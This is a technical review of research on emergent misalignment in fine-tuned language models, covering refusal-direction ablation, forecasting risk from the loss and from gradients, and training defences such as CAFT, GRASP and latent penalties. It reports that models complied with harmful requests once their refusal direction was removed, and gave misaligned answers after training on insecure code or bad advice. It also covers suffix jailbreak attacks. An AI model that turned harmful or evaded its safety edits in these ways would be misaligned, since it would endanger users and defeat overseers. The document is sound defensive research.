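Researchers removed or weakened the refusal direction in five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights, which made the models comply with harmful requests. In separate copies, they amplified a direction for short answers. They then fine-tuned all the weights of the edited models on ordinary data, using either supervised training or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a model of human preferences scores highly.

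| Average over five models | Original | After the edit | Edit, then supervised training | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Supervised training restored much of the refusal, even though only about 0.1% of its examples were refusals. Recovery varied widely between models. SOLAR-10.7B returned to its original refusal rate, while Llama-3-8B fell from 98% to 4% after the edit and rose to 45% after training. The two training methods used different datasets, so the table doesn't show that RLHF is gentler. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly each setup rewards refusing, but they didn't test this by varying the number of refusals.

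Later training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any of the 20 runs. It changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random directions, but almost none of that change moved them back towards their original values. The amount of refusal that returned also didn't correlate significantly with how far the direction's original strength in the weights recovered. The restored refusals apparently relied on a different mechanism, which Glass and colleagues didn't identify. They also didn't test whether steering along the old direction still affects these refusals.

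A developer who checks only that the edit is still in the weights would therefore wrongly conclude that it still works. An edit can also fail without further training. Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the matrices that write to the residual stream, then steered the edited model towards the persona. Misalignment started at the same steering strength as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again, about 97% of the structure was still inside the subspace the edit was supposed to clear.

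Nadaf explains this as a mismatch between the directions that are easy to read from the activations and those through which fine-tuning changes the weights. In one published misaligned model, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change, and subtracting it didn't reduce the misalignment. Finding a steering direction in a model's activations therefore doesn't show a developer which weights to change.

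## Forecasts from the loss and the first training step

A projection score measures where the training answers lie along a trait direction, but fine-tuning moves a model in whatever way lowers its loss, and the two don't always agree. For example, answers that quote threats at length to condemn them might have a high projection on a malice direction, even though a more malicious model would be no better at predicting them. Another way to forecast is to test whether moving the model along the direction would lower its loss on the dataset.

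If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's activation, adding a small multiple α of the unit direction *v* to that activation changes the loss by about α(g · v). For example, let *v* be (0.6, 0.8). If *g* is (−0.3, −0.4), then g · v = −0.5, and α = 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.05. If *g* is (0.4, −0.3), then g · v = 0, and the loss barely changes. The projection difference roughly approximates this dot product, and measuring the loss directly avoids the loosest step in its derivation.

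### Steered loss

Wang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o's toxic persona latent. They compared the original model's loss on each dataset with and without steering:

ΔL = L(D; h + αv) − L(D; h),

where *D* is the dataset and *h* stands for the activations. A negative value means that the persona makes the training answers easier to predict. The loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost all the datasets of correct advice. They suggest that the steered loss might therefore predict which datasets will cause misalignment.

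They tested whether the change in loss could distinguish incorrect advice from correct advice. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.82 for individual prompts and 0.91 when they averaged over 6,000 prompts. A random ranking would have an area equal to the share of incorrect advice in the test. If each correct dataset came with an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong version, as in their main experiments, that share would be about two thirds, and 0.82 would be only about 0.15 above chance.

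The test was also only about whether the advice was correct, which a person could often tell by reading it. It didn't cover how misaligned each dataset would make the model, or include a pair like insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material. Wang and colleagues had also found the latent using models already fine-tuned on some of these datasets, so this was not a forecast for new data.

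The steering strength matters too, because a strong enough push in any direction makes text harder to predict. Suppose the change in loss at strength α is −0.5α + 0.25α². The loss falls by 0.25 at a strength of 1 but rises by 0.75 at a strength of 3, so the same dataset would look risky in the first test and safe in the second. Using the slope at zero strength avoids this problem, although it describes only very small pushes.

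### The loss-shortcut probe

Drake and Eberstadt measure such a slope,

s = dL(D; h + αv)/dα at α = 0,

for models in the Qwen2.5 family. Their idea is that the persona which LoRA strengthens on insecure code is a shortcut, meaning a cheap way to lower the loss. The slope should then be negative at the start of training. In the 32-billion-weight chat model it was −0.52 for insecure code and about zero for a random direction.

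However, the slope for secure code was −0.37, and training on secure code doesn't cause broad misalignment. Most of the benefit of moving along the persona direction is therefore unrelated to the security holes. The starting slope also can't predict how the training method will affect the outcome, since it is the same for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

Drake and Eberstadt measured the slope again at the end of full fine-tuning, on four datasets. A large slope at that point suggests that the trained model's fit to its data still depends on the persona. The table gives the slope's absolute value, which their ranking also uses. Each misalignment rate is the share of all answers that were misaligned, averaged over models trained from the base and chat versions.

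| Training data | Rated explicitness of harm | Size of slope after training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |

Ranking the datasets by slope gives the correct order, whereas ranking them by how openly harmful the data are rated reverses the order of the three advice datasets. This is some evidence that the slope measures more than harmful content.

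Four datasets are weak evidence, though. They can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random score would get the right order about 4% of the time. Drake and Eberstadt had also built their account around the fact that full fine-tuning on insecure code causes almost no misalignment. If only the order of the other three datasets counts as a prediction, a random score would get it right one time in six. Each slope comes from a single training run, so the three larger ones might come out in a different order in another run. Drake and Eberstadt call the result tentative.

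The probe also failed to flag a misaligned model. In the 7-billion-weight version, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 24% of answers misaligned, but the slope afterwards was only 0.013. The paper's explanation is that this dataset can lead to misalignment directly, without the persona acting as a shortcut. But it gives the same explanation for the 32-billion-weight model, where bad medical advice had the largest slope of the four. Slopes from models of different sizes aren't strictly comparable, but the explanation doesn't show when a small slope means a dataset is safe.

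A developer can't compute the slopes in the table before training, although Drake and Eberstadt say that the probe orders the datasets "prospectively." Once the fine-tuned model exists, asking it questions is a simpler way to find out whether it is misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt report slopes from before training only for insecure and secure code. A real forecast would also need those slopes for the three advice datasets.

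### The first training step

Nadaf measures the effect of an actual weight update instead of a push to the activations, and so needs no trait direction. The method replaces the misalignment rate with a quantity that has a gradient. For a test question *q*, the misalignment margin is

M = log p(a⁺ | q) − log p(a⁻ | q),

where a⁺ is a misaligned answer and a⁻ an aligned answer of similar length. Both came from the same pool, written by three published misaligned models, so that the margin wouldn't simply reflect a difference in style between two models. Nadaf made 195 such pairs and grouped them by prompt into 75 clusters.

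The next step is to find how the first update would change the margin. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. At the first step there is only one gradient to average, so the result is *g*/|*g*|, which is either 1 or −1. Apart from the learning rate, the first step on dataset *D* is therefore

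u = −sign(∇L(D)),

and the first-step reading for a test question is the inner product

R = ∇M · u.

A positive reading means that the first step makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one.

Suppose a model had only two weights, with a loss gradient of (3, −0.1) and a margin gradient of (0.2, 0.5). The first Adam step is (−1, 1), so the reading is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. Plain gradient descent would instead move along (−3, 0.1), for a reading of −0.6 + 0.05 = −0.55. The same data can push the margin in opposite directions under two optimisers, so the reading applies only to the optimiser used in training.

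Nadaf computed the step for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 64 examples of each dataset. Insecure code pushed the margin up more than the same code presented as teaching material in 52 of the 75 clusters (69%). The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was only about 7% as large as the effect the two datasets shared. Their readings correlated at 0.99 across clusters.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) seems to find the opposite. It also compares datasets with identical answers but differently framed prompts, and suggests that their gradients could lead training in opposing directions. Both findings can be true because the margin depends on only a tiny part of each step. For example, the steps (0.02, 1) and (0.02, −1) point in almost opposite directions, but if a margin depends only on the first weight, both steps raise it by the same amount.

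### What the reading forecasts

To test the reading as a forecast, Nadaf fine-tuned the model three times on each dataset and measured the margin at six points in training. The first-step reading predicted how far each cluster's margin would move, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 from step 20 to step 375, which means it explained about 60% of the variation between clusters.

Forecasting 375 steps of training from the first one is less remarkable than it sounds, because nearly all the movement happened early. With insecure code, the average margin had risen by 37.4 at step 20 and by 39.5 at step 375, so a forecast that was right at step 20 was bound to be nearly as good at the end.

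The reading also mostly predicts how easily each question's margin moves, regardless of the training data. The reading from one dataset predicted movement under the other dataset nearly as well as under its own. The margin rose by 35.0 even after training on the teaching material. The correlation of about 0.8 is therefore evidence that Nadaf can predict which questions' margins will move, not which dataset is dangerous.

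The readings for other kinds of data make this clearer. The table gives them as cosines between each weight change and the margin's gradient, so they don't depend on the size of the change.

| Weight change | Mean cosine with the margin's gradient |
|---|---|
| First step on insecure code with prompts and answers mismatched | 0.0317 |
| First step on ordinary chat with good answers | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
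| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step on insecure code as teaching material | 0.0179 |
| Full training on bad medical, financial or sports advice | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
| Random step | 0.000003 |

Someone using these values to screen datasets would reject ordinary chat before insecure code. The weight changes that produced the three published misaligned models have the lowest cosines of any trained change, between a seventh and a fifth of the cosine for the first step on insecure code. Almost any training on real text seems to raise the margin at first, and Nadaf doesn't know why. Only comparisons between datasets with the same answers, such as insecure code and its educational version, seem informative about misalignment.

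Even that difference didn't appear in the models' behaviour. The models trained on insecure code gave slightly fewer misaligned answers than those trained on the teaching material. One reason may be that the margin compares two fixed answers, and the model may never write either. The margin averaged about −79 before training, so a rise of 40 still leaves the misaligned answer far less likely than the aligned one on most questions.

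The model may also be too small for a fair test with insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were generally more affected. It also found that models master the trained task before they become misaligned, and that stopping early usually prevents the misalignment. If misalignment develops late in training, the first step may not predict it.

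### Gradients of single examples

*Follow the Gradient* scores individual training examples with a related measure, comparing each example's gradient with the gradients of harmful answers. In a Mistral model already fine-tuned on insecure code, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. In a similarly trained Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Both models were already misaligned and had produced the harmful answers themselves, so these results explain the effects of past training rather than forecast them.

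A second experiment did score the data before training. Researchers computed gradients for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, using a model with only 0.6 billion weights. To save time, they used only the last four blocks of layers and compressed the gradients. The job took about an hour on eight high-end GPUs. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, and trained three other small models on the rest.

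The table shows how often an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request succeeded against each model.

| Model | All data | 20% removed by a judge model | 20% removed by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradients found examples that weakened the models' safety and that a judge reading the text missed. The researchers retrained the models and the behaviour changed, so there is better evidence that this forecast is useful than there is for any of the three dataset-level measures. But the result concerns resistance to attacks, and the same filter might not prevent emergent misalignment.

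### Comparison with projection

| Measure | Information needed | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection difference | A trait direction and the starting model's own answers | Generating those answers | Strong correlations, mostly on datasets built to show or exclude a trait |
| Steered loss | A trait direction | Two forward passes per example | Separates most incorrect advice from correct advice |
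| Loss-shortcut probe, as used to rank datasets | A trait direction and the finished fine-tuned model | A full fine-tuning run | Correct order for four datasets in one model, but a near-zero slope for a misaligned smaller one |
| First-step reading | Pairs of aligned and misaligned answers | One gradient for the dataset and one for each pair | Separates insecure code from the same code as teaching material, but rates ordinary chat as worse than both |

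Projection has the most evidence and needs the least prior knowledge, since researchers can compute a persona vector by prompting the starting model. The other three measures all used already misaligned models, either to find the direction or to write the test answers. The steered loss would work with an ordinary persona vector instead, and it probably takes the least compute of the four because the model doesn't have to generate anything.

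The steered loss is therefore the most promising of the three for practical use, but it needs a harder test. Researchers could compute it on insecure code, the educational version and ordinary chat before any training, then fine-tune a model known to become misaligned on the insecure code but not on the other two. They would also need to compute the projection difference on the same data, because the extra information in the loss is useful only if it corrects some of projection's mistakes.

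## Training experiments that remove a direction

If fine-tuning makes a model malicious by strengthening a direction the model already has, training without that direction should prevent at least some of the malice. Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced the best-known method for doing this, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), in 2025. CAFT removes chosen directions from the model's activations each time the model processes a training text. After training, the developer stops removing them and uses the model normally.

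### How concept ablation fine-tuning works

As Drake and Eberstadt and Nadaf restate it, the method has five steps.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the data, so that it becomes misaligned.
2. Compare the copy with the original model and collect candidate directions. These are either principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, or latents of a sparse autoencoder.
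3. Have a person interpret the candidates and keep those that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the same data, projecting the chosen directions out of the activations on every forward pass.
5. Test the new model without the projection.

Let *V* be a matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, each of length one and perpendicular to the others. In step 4, an activation *h* becomes

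h′ = h − V(Vᵀh).

This is the ablation described earlier, applied to several directions at once. With just one direction, (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 3) has a projection of 3.6, and subtracting 3.6 times the direction leaves (−0.16, 0.12).

The gradient loses the same component on its way back through the layer. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to h′, the gradient with respect to *h* is

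g − V(Vᵀg).

Multiplying g − VVᵀg by Vᵀ gives Vᵀg − (VᵀV)(Vᵀg), which is zero because VᵀV is the identity matrix. For example, if g is (1, 0), its component along (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48) leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to the direction. Moving the original activation along (0.6, 0.8) no longer changes the loss.

This is true only at the layers with a projection. Later layers can write along the same direction again, and other changes to the weights may move the activations along it by accident, since the loss doesn't penalize that either.

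When the developer stops removing the direction after training, the activation (2, 3) again has a projection of 3.6 onto that direction, unless training changed the activation. The method is meant to stop fine-tuning from strengthening the concept or relying on it, not to delete the concept from the finished model.

Drake and Eberstadt report that CAFT reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, using principal components, and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. The tenfold figure is approximate. According to Nadaf, no single experiment produced exactly that reduction, and the results for each model varied severalfold depending on whether the directions were principal components or SAE latents.

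### Removing a single persona direction

Drake and Eberstadt tested a simpler version that they call persona-orthogonal fine-tuning. They used a single difference-of-means direction computed from misaligned and aligned answers, which avoids the search through many candidates but still requires a misaligned model to write the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA while ablating this direction in a band of late layers, and tested the model with the ablation switched off.

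With the persona direction ablated, 1.6% of all sampled answers were misaligned, compared with 4.4% with a random direction ablated and 4.75% with no ablation. Among coherent prose answers, the rate was 2.0% with the persona direction ablated and 5.1% with the random one. Each model gave 800 answers, so the 1.6% and 4.4% rates correspond to about 13 and about 35 misaligned answers. Each model comes from a single training run, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

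They also conclude that the model kept the narrow skill, because 8.0% of its coherent code was insecure, compared with 10.4% for the random control. However, the figure was 27.8% for an ordinary LoRA model in a related experiment. If these figures are comparable, both ablations prevented well over half of the narrow learning. Ablating any direction during training would then greatly reduce the narrow skill, and ablating the persona direction would reduce it only slightly more than ablating a random one. The loss of narrow skill wouldn't explain the fall in misalignment, though, because the random ablation reduced the skill nearly as much and left the misalignment almost unchanged.

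The insecure-code experiment is the only one in which Drake and Eberstadt ablated the direction during training. They ran the ablation described earlier, which halved misalignment, on a model that had already been trained on bad medical advice. Ablating the direction in every layer of that model lowered the misalignment rate further, to 3.1%, but made the answers less coherent. Nadaf cites both results as replications of removal during training, but the medical-advice result is not one.

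Drake and Eberstadt argue that removing a direction works for covert data such as insecure code but may backfire for openly harmful data such as bad medical advice. Their evidence for backfiring comes from steering a model away from the direction during training, which pushes the projection onto that direction below zero instead of setting it to zero. They didn't try setting the projection to zero during training on the medical data.

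### Removing a persona subspace

Nadaf tested the openly harmful case. The experiment used persona directions extracted from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning, so it didn't need a misaligned model to find them. Nadaf then trained the model on risky financial advice with LoRA while projecting out up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 of 48, and evaluated it without the projection.

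| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Persona subspace removed during training |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, one pass | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Risky financial advice, two passes | 25.3% | 0.02% |
| Reckless advice about extreme sports, one pass | 25.9% | 0.0% |

The first row combines three training runs and 2,100 answers for each condition. Removing a random subspace of the same rank from the same layers left the rate of misaligned answers at 27.5%. The ordinary model gave misaligned answers in 58 of 83 groups of related questions, and the model trained without the persona subspace gave them in none. That model also showed no temporary misalignment during training. A quarter of the way through, its rate was zero, compared with 30.0% for the ordinary model.

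In this experiment, misalignment stayed close to zero during the second pass through the data. That pass is a useful test because misalignment came back at that point in an experiment that penalised features instead of projecting them out. The result is surprising because the projection acted on only three layers, and every layer after those three could still use the persona directions.

One weakness of the random control is that a random subspace probably contains less of the model's normal activity than the persona subspace does. Before the experiment, Nadaf had planned to switch to a different main test if typical projections onto every persona direction were below 5% of the activations' length. That didn't happen, so at least one direction reached 5%, whereas about 1% would be typical for a random direction in a space of this size. A fairer control would remove an unrelated subspace that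 the model uses equally heavily, such as one for writing style. Nadaf also drew only one random subspace and used it in all three runs.

### Whether the lost task shows a lack of selectivity

Nadaf decided in advance that the narrow trained behaviour should fall by no more than five percentage points. It fell from 90.2% to zero, but was 89.4% with the random control.

The scoring makes this result hard to interpret. The narrow behaviour was reckless financial advice, and an answer to a financial question counted as showing it if the judge's alignment score was below 50. An answer to an unrelated question counted as misaligned if its score was below 30. Anything that raises alignment scores on all questions will therefore lower both rates. A benign fine-tune that kept its task completely under the same projection doesn't resolve this, because its trained answers were supposed to get high scores,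 and an aligned model would get those whether or not it had learned anything from the data.

The loss of the narrow behaviour is still real. A model that had learned to recommend reckless investments would have received low scores for them. The model trained with the projection gave no such advice, so it didn't learn what the data taught. What the scoring can't show is *why* it didn't. There are at least three possibilities:

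- The projection removed a harmful disposition, and reckless financial advice is one form of that disposition.
- It removed the model's ability to take on any character.
- It stopped the model from learning much at all from this dataset.

The alignment scores are compatible with the last possibility, because they barely distinguish the trained model from one that learned nothing. With the projection, the trained model averaged about 93 out of 100. The original model, with no fine-tuning and only a small random vector added to its activations, scored 95 on the same questions.

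Nadaf did not measure this model's loss on held-out financial advice, which would show whether it had learned anything, or ask it to portray a reckless adviser, which would show whether it could still play the part.

The drop in task performance doesn't prove that the method is unselective. The training data consisted only of bad advice, so even a perfectly selective method might keep the model from learning the task, because there may be nothing harmless to preserve. But the experiment provides no evidence of selectivity either. The insecure-code experiment is a better test of selectivity because Drake and Eberstadt scored the security of the code separately from the alignment of other answers.

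### The effect of timing and place

Nadaf also removed the same persona directions at other times and in other parts of the model. The table gives the misalignment rate for each version that Nadaf measured by judging answers.

| What the intervention did | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the directions from the activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% with a random subspace |
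| Removed them from the weight gradients during training | 26.6% | 26.7% without a filter |
| Kept *only* the part of the weight gradients along them | 11.5% | 26.7% without a filter |
| Removed them from the activations of a finished model as it answered | 17.7% | 27.9% without removal, 28.2% with a random subspace |

Filtering the weight gradients stopped the matrices that write to the residual stream from learning to write along the persona directions. This had no effect on misalignment and left the narrow behaviour intact, at 81.9% compared with 80.1% without the filter. Unlike projecting the activations, filtering the gradients leaves the forward pass unchanged, so later layers still receive whatever lies along the persona directions and can learn to respond to it.

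The activations can also move along a filtered direction even when no weight has learned to write along it. Suppose the filtered direction is (0.6, 0.8), and an existing later layer adds this vector multiplied by the first number in the activation. Fine-tuning may teach an earlier layer to add (2, −1.5), which the filter allows because it is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8). The first number rises by 2, so the later layer adds an extra (1.2, 1.6), and the projection onto the filtered direction rises by 2.

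Keeping only the part of the gradients inside the persona subspace still led to 11.5% misalignment, with the narrow behaviour at 50.7%. Training along the persona directions can therefore cause misalignment, but fine-tuning can also cause it without changing the model along those directions.

Nadaf used adapters on seven types of weight matrix when projecting the activations, but only on the two types that write to the residual stream when filtering the gradients. Each result is still informative when compared with its own control, but the gap between zero and 26.6% may partly come from the different adapters, not just from the difference between activations and weights.

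The last row of the table is the experiment on a finished model described earlier, where removing the persona directions prevented only about a third of the misalignment. Training may at first depend on these directions to produce the broad misbehaviour, but then create other ways of producing it. Or projecting them out may be less effective when the model hasn't adapted to the projection. Nadaf's measurements can't distinguish between these explanations.

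Three edits to the weights after training also failed. Two were described earlier. In the third, Nadaf tried to remove a general tendency to be harmful without removing the ability to portray a harmful author. If anything, the edit reduced the ability more than the tendency.

The model with the persona directions removed from its writing matrices also became more inclined towards misaligned answers after a prompt that invited the bad behaviour. An edited model that looks safe on ordinary questions may therefore be unsafe with a different prompt. But these failures are less general than three separate attempts would suggest, because all three edits converted activation directions into weight directions in the same simple way, and Nadaf evaluated them using the log-probabilities of fixed answers rather than answers the models wrote.

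### Filtering gradients with directions from the weights

A different choice of directions seems to make gradient filtering work. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, take the directions from the weight change itself. Their method, called GRASP, trains an ordinary LoRA adapter first. For each matrix, it finds the largest component of the trained change, which consists of an output direction *u* and an input direction *w*. It then discards the adapter and trains again from the start, replacing each matrix's gradient *G* with

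G′ = G − (uᵀGw) uwᵀ.

This is a narrower restriction than Nadaf's filter. It stops the matrix from learning to write *u* in response to the input *w*, but the matrix can still learn to write along *u* in response to other inputs. For example, let u = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (1, 0), and let the rows of *G* be (2, 1) and (1, 0). Then uᵀGw = 2, and the rows of G′ are (0.8, 1) and (−0.6, 0). For the input (1, 0), G′ gives (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to *u*. For the input (0, 1), it gives the same output as *G*, (1, 0), which has a component of 0.6 along *u*.

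Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that concept ablation removes a concept even where the model legitimately needs it. For example, a model learning to detect malicious code may have to represent malicious intent. They therefore want to prevent only the new association between the concept and the task.

GRASP reportedly removed all the misalignment caused by training a 32-billion-parameter coding model on insecure code, while keeping 98% of the task performance. In a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model, it reduced the misalignment caused by training on bad medical advice about fivefold.

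Their mathematical argument explains when the largest component should be the unwanted one. Let *a* be the average strength with which the examples push the model towards the persona, *m* the size of the average push towards the task, and *r* the number of directions over which the task is spread. Apart from an error that shrinks as the dataset grows, the overlap between the largest component and the persona component is at least

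1 − 2m/(a√r),

where 1 is a perfect match. If the task's push is a quarter as strong as the persona's and spread over 25 directions, the overlap is at least 0.9. If the two are equally strong and the task covers four directions, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. More data doesn't help in that case.

The argument depends on the assumption that every example pushes the weights towards the persona in the same way, and much more strongly than it pushes them towards the task. This may be reasonable when every answer in a dataset seems to come from the same malicious author, but the examples usually share a topic too. The activation traces described earlier mostly contained words about the training topic, so the largest component of a weight change might represent a topic such as finance instead of malice. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the components before removing them,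 but this requires some of the human judgement that the method is meant to avoid.

Directions taken from weights don't always work either. In another experiment, Nadaf found eight output directions common to the weight changes of three published misaligned models, and prevented a new fine-tune from writing along them. The misalignment rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, which is within the sampling error for about 700 answers per model. In a test with fixed answers, removing these directions had a larger effect than removing random ones, but it also greatly reduced the model's ability to portray a harmful author. GRASP may work better because it takes its directions from a run on the same data and uses the input directions too. Testing both sets of directions on one model would settle this.

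### Other traits, and tests with something to preserve

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with tests in which a model should learn a narrow behaviour without extending it to other subjects. A method that stops all generalisation will do well on such a test, even though developers usually want useful lessons to generalise.

Their own datasets each teach a desired trait and an unwanted one, both of which should spread beyond the training topic. These datasets can test whether a method blocks only the unwanted trait, which a dataset of bad advice alone can't do. In one of them, the answers give reckless advice about extreme sports in French. A selective method should produce a model that answers in French on every subject without being misaligned.

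They compared CAFT with several other methods in nine such setups, using models from five families. The unwanted traits included emergent misalignment, sycophancy, hate speech, a poetic style and the ability to write in a cipher. Averaged over all nine setups, at least one other method did as well as CAFT or better on both traits, and strictly better on one. Two methods that add the unwanted trait during training did better than CAFT: inoculation prompting, which asks for the trait in the training prompt, and preventative steering, which adds the trait's direction to the activations.

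In three of the setups (the cipher, hate speech, and sycophancy in a model without assistant training), a prompt couldn't reliably make the starting model show the unwanted trait. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these setups, and CAFT did slightly better. Preventative steering succeeded in two of the three.

The averages have wide confidence intervals, and results differed a lot between setups, so the ranking might change with other traits. Riché and colleagues were also comparing CAFT with their own method. Still, these are the broadest tests of concept ablation, and they suggest that the large reductions on insecure code were favourable cases.

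Removal has also had some success with political bias, using GRASP instead of CAFT. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained a model on financial advice from Reddit, selected to lean right, and the model's answers on unrelated political subjects also moved to the right. GRASP more than halved this shift, and the model's financial advice had better content than with any other method they tried. Data like these are closer to what a developer might use, because the advice is worth learning and the bias is a side effect of its source.

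### Choosing what to remove

CAFT depends on a person choosing which directions to remove. Nadaf reports that when Casademunt and colleagues skipped this step and removed the leading principal components, the misalignment disappeared but the model no longer learned the intended task. Those components, which capture the largest changes during fine-tuning, evidently included much of what the data were supposed to teach. A drop in misalignment therefore isn't enough to show that someone chose the right directions, and a test also has to measure how well the model learned the task.

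A person choosing which candidate directions to remove needs to know what they are looking for. With insecure code, researchers knew to look for malice because emergent misalignment had already been discovered. Otherwise, they might have kept the malicious directions and removed some harmless feature of the code. Nadaf's directions don't require a completed misaligned fine-tune, but someone must guess that a reckless author is the problem. GRASP requires no such guess, but it needs a first training run and assumes that the unwanted lesson is the largest one.

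A direction from a related dataset may not be enough, since the insecure-code direction didn't reduce misalignment in the finished medical-advice model. But Drake and Eberstadt tested the direction only after training, so it might still have been useful during training.

Developers who already have a misaligned fine-tuned model may also find it easier to add harmless answers to the training data. Nadaf reports that Casademunt and colleagues found that 100 such answers reduced misalignment as much as concept ablation did. Concept ablation is therefore most useful when a developer knows which concept is causing the problem but can't change the data.

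## Training experiments that penalise chosen features

Concept ablation stops a model from using a direction during training, even where the original model used it. A penalty is milder because it does not change the activations directly and increases the loss only when fine-tuning strengthens a feature beyond its original level. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) applied such a penalty to sparse autoencoder latents that they had first shown to control misalignment.

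### Choosing the latents

Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an SAE with about 131,000 latents at layer 20 of 32. They first fine-tuned the model on incorrect financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned. Like Wang and colleagues, they then compared the model before and after fine-tuning, but they steered in both directions from the start.

1. On the same 44 prompts as Wang and colleagues, they found the 250 latents whose activation had risen most and the 250 whose activation had fallen most.
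2. They steered with each of these at a fixed strength, to see whether it could induce misalignment in the original model and repair it in the misaligned one. They kept at most 80.
3. For each remaining latent, they found the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and measured both effects again.
4. From the latents that could do both, they chose the 20 that repaired the most misalignment.

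Requiring both effects is sensible, since Vetter and colleagues found that features which induce misalignment often can't remove it.

### How the penalty works

The new loss is

L = L(SFT) + λ · E[ Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)² + Σ max(0, zₖ⁰ − zₖ)² ],

where L(SFT) is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and E is an average over the tokens of the training answers. The activation of latent *k* is *zₖ* in the model being trained and *zₖ⁰* in a frozen copy of the original model reading the same text. The first sum covers latents that rose in the misaligned model, and the second covers those that fell. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

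If a latent that rose in the misaligned model has an activation of 0.5 on some token in the original model and 0.8 in the model being trained, the excess is 0.3, and the latent adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the sum. If its activation drops to 0.2 instead, it adds nothing, because the penalty is one-sided. With λ = 1,000, an excess of 0.3 on every token would add 90 to the loss, far more than better predictions of the answers could subtract. An excess of 0.01 would add only 0.1.

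Because the comparison uses the same text, the latent can still respond to an answer about fraud as strongly as it did before fine-tuning. The penalty also applies no matter which weights raised the activation, whereas Nadaf's filter on weight gradients allowed existing layers to keep writing along the persona directions.

### Results on financial advice and other subjects

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the models on 29 prompts that they had not used to choose the latents. Two judge models rated the answers, and a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 again counted as misaligned. Ordinary fine-tuning on the financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40%. With the penalty at λ = 1,000, the share was 21%, almost no answers were incoherent, and the model still gave bad financial advice about as often as without the penalty. At λ = 100,000, the share fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers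 were incoherent.

Some of that incoherence probably came from the later layers. The penalty at layer 20 can't affect the weights after it, so those weights keep adapting to the training data unrestricted. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32, misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, while incoherence stayed close to its level in training without a penalty.

The same 20 latents, found with financial advice, also reduced misalignment in models trained on vulnerable code or on bad advice about health, law, careers, education or cars. With λ = 13,000, the average reduction over these six subjects was 93%. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the rate of the narrow trained behaviour fell by 4.14% in relative terms. A developer could therefore reuse the latents without first training a misaligned model on each new dataset. But all these datasets derive from the same earlier study,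 so they may resemble each other more than a customer's data would resemble them.

A larger set of 42 latents did even better, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for it. Misalignment fell by between 95 and 98%, and the trained bad behaviour became either 25% or 40% *more* common than without the penalty. Some of these latents came from a model trained on health advice, so health was no longer a new subject for this set. Smaller experiments on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each with its own latents, also found large reductions in misalignment.

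### Which latents matter

Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment. This is a weak control because few latents in such a large dictionary are active on any token, so penalising a random 20 restricts very little. A better control penalised the 20 latents whose activations had changed most during training, selected without steering tests. This reduced misalignment much less than penalising the 20 chosen with steering tests, so the tests help identify which latents to penalise.

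The direction in which each latent changes also matters. Misalignment fell less when Ustaomeroglu and Qu shuffled which latents they penalised for rising and which for falling, or when they penalised only one of the two groups.

No single latent seems to be responsible for the misalignment. Penalising more latents reduced misalignment, with a sharp drop when the number went from 10 to 13. Penalising the three added latents by themselves had little effect, so the drop depended on penalising enough latents together. Penalising very large sets also tended to weaken the narrow trained behaviour, and combining a large set with a strong penalty could make training unstable.

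### Comparison with other defences

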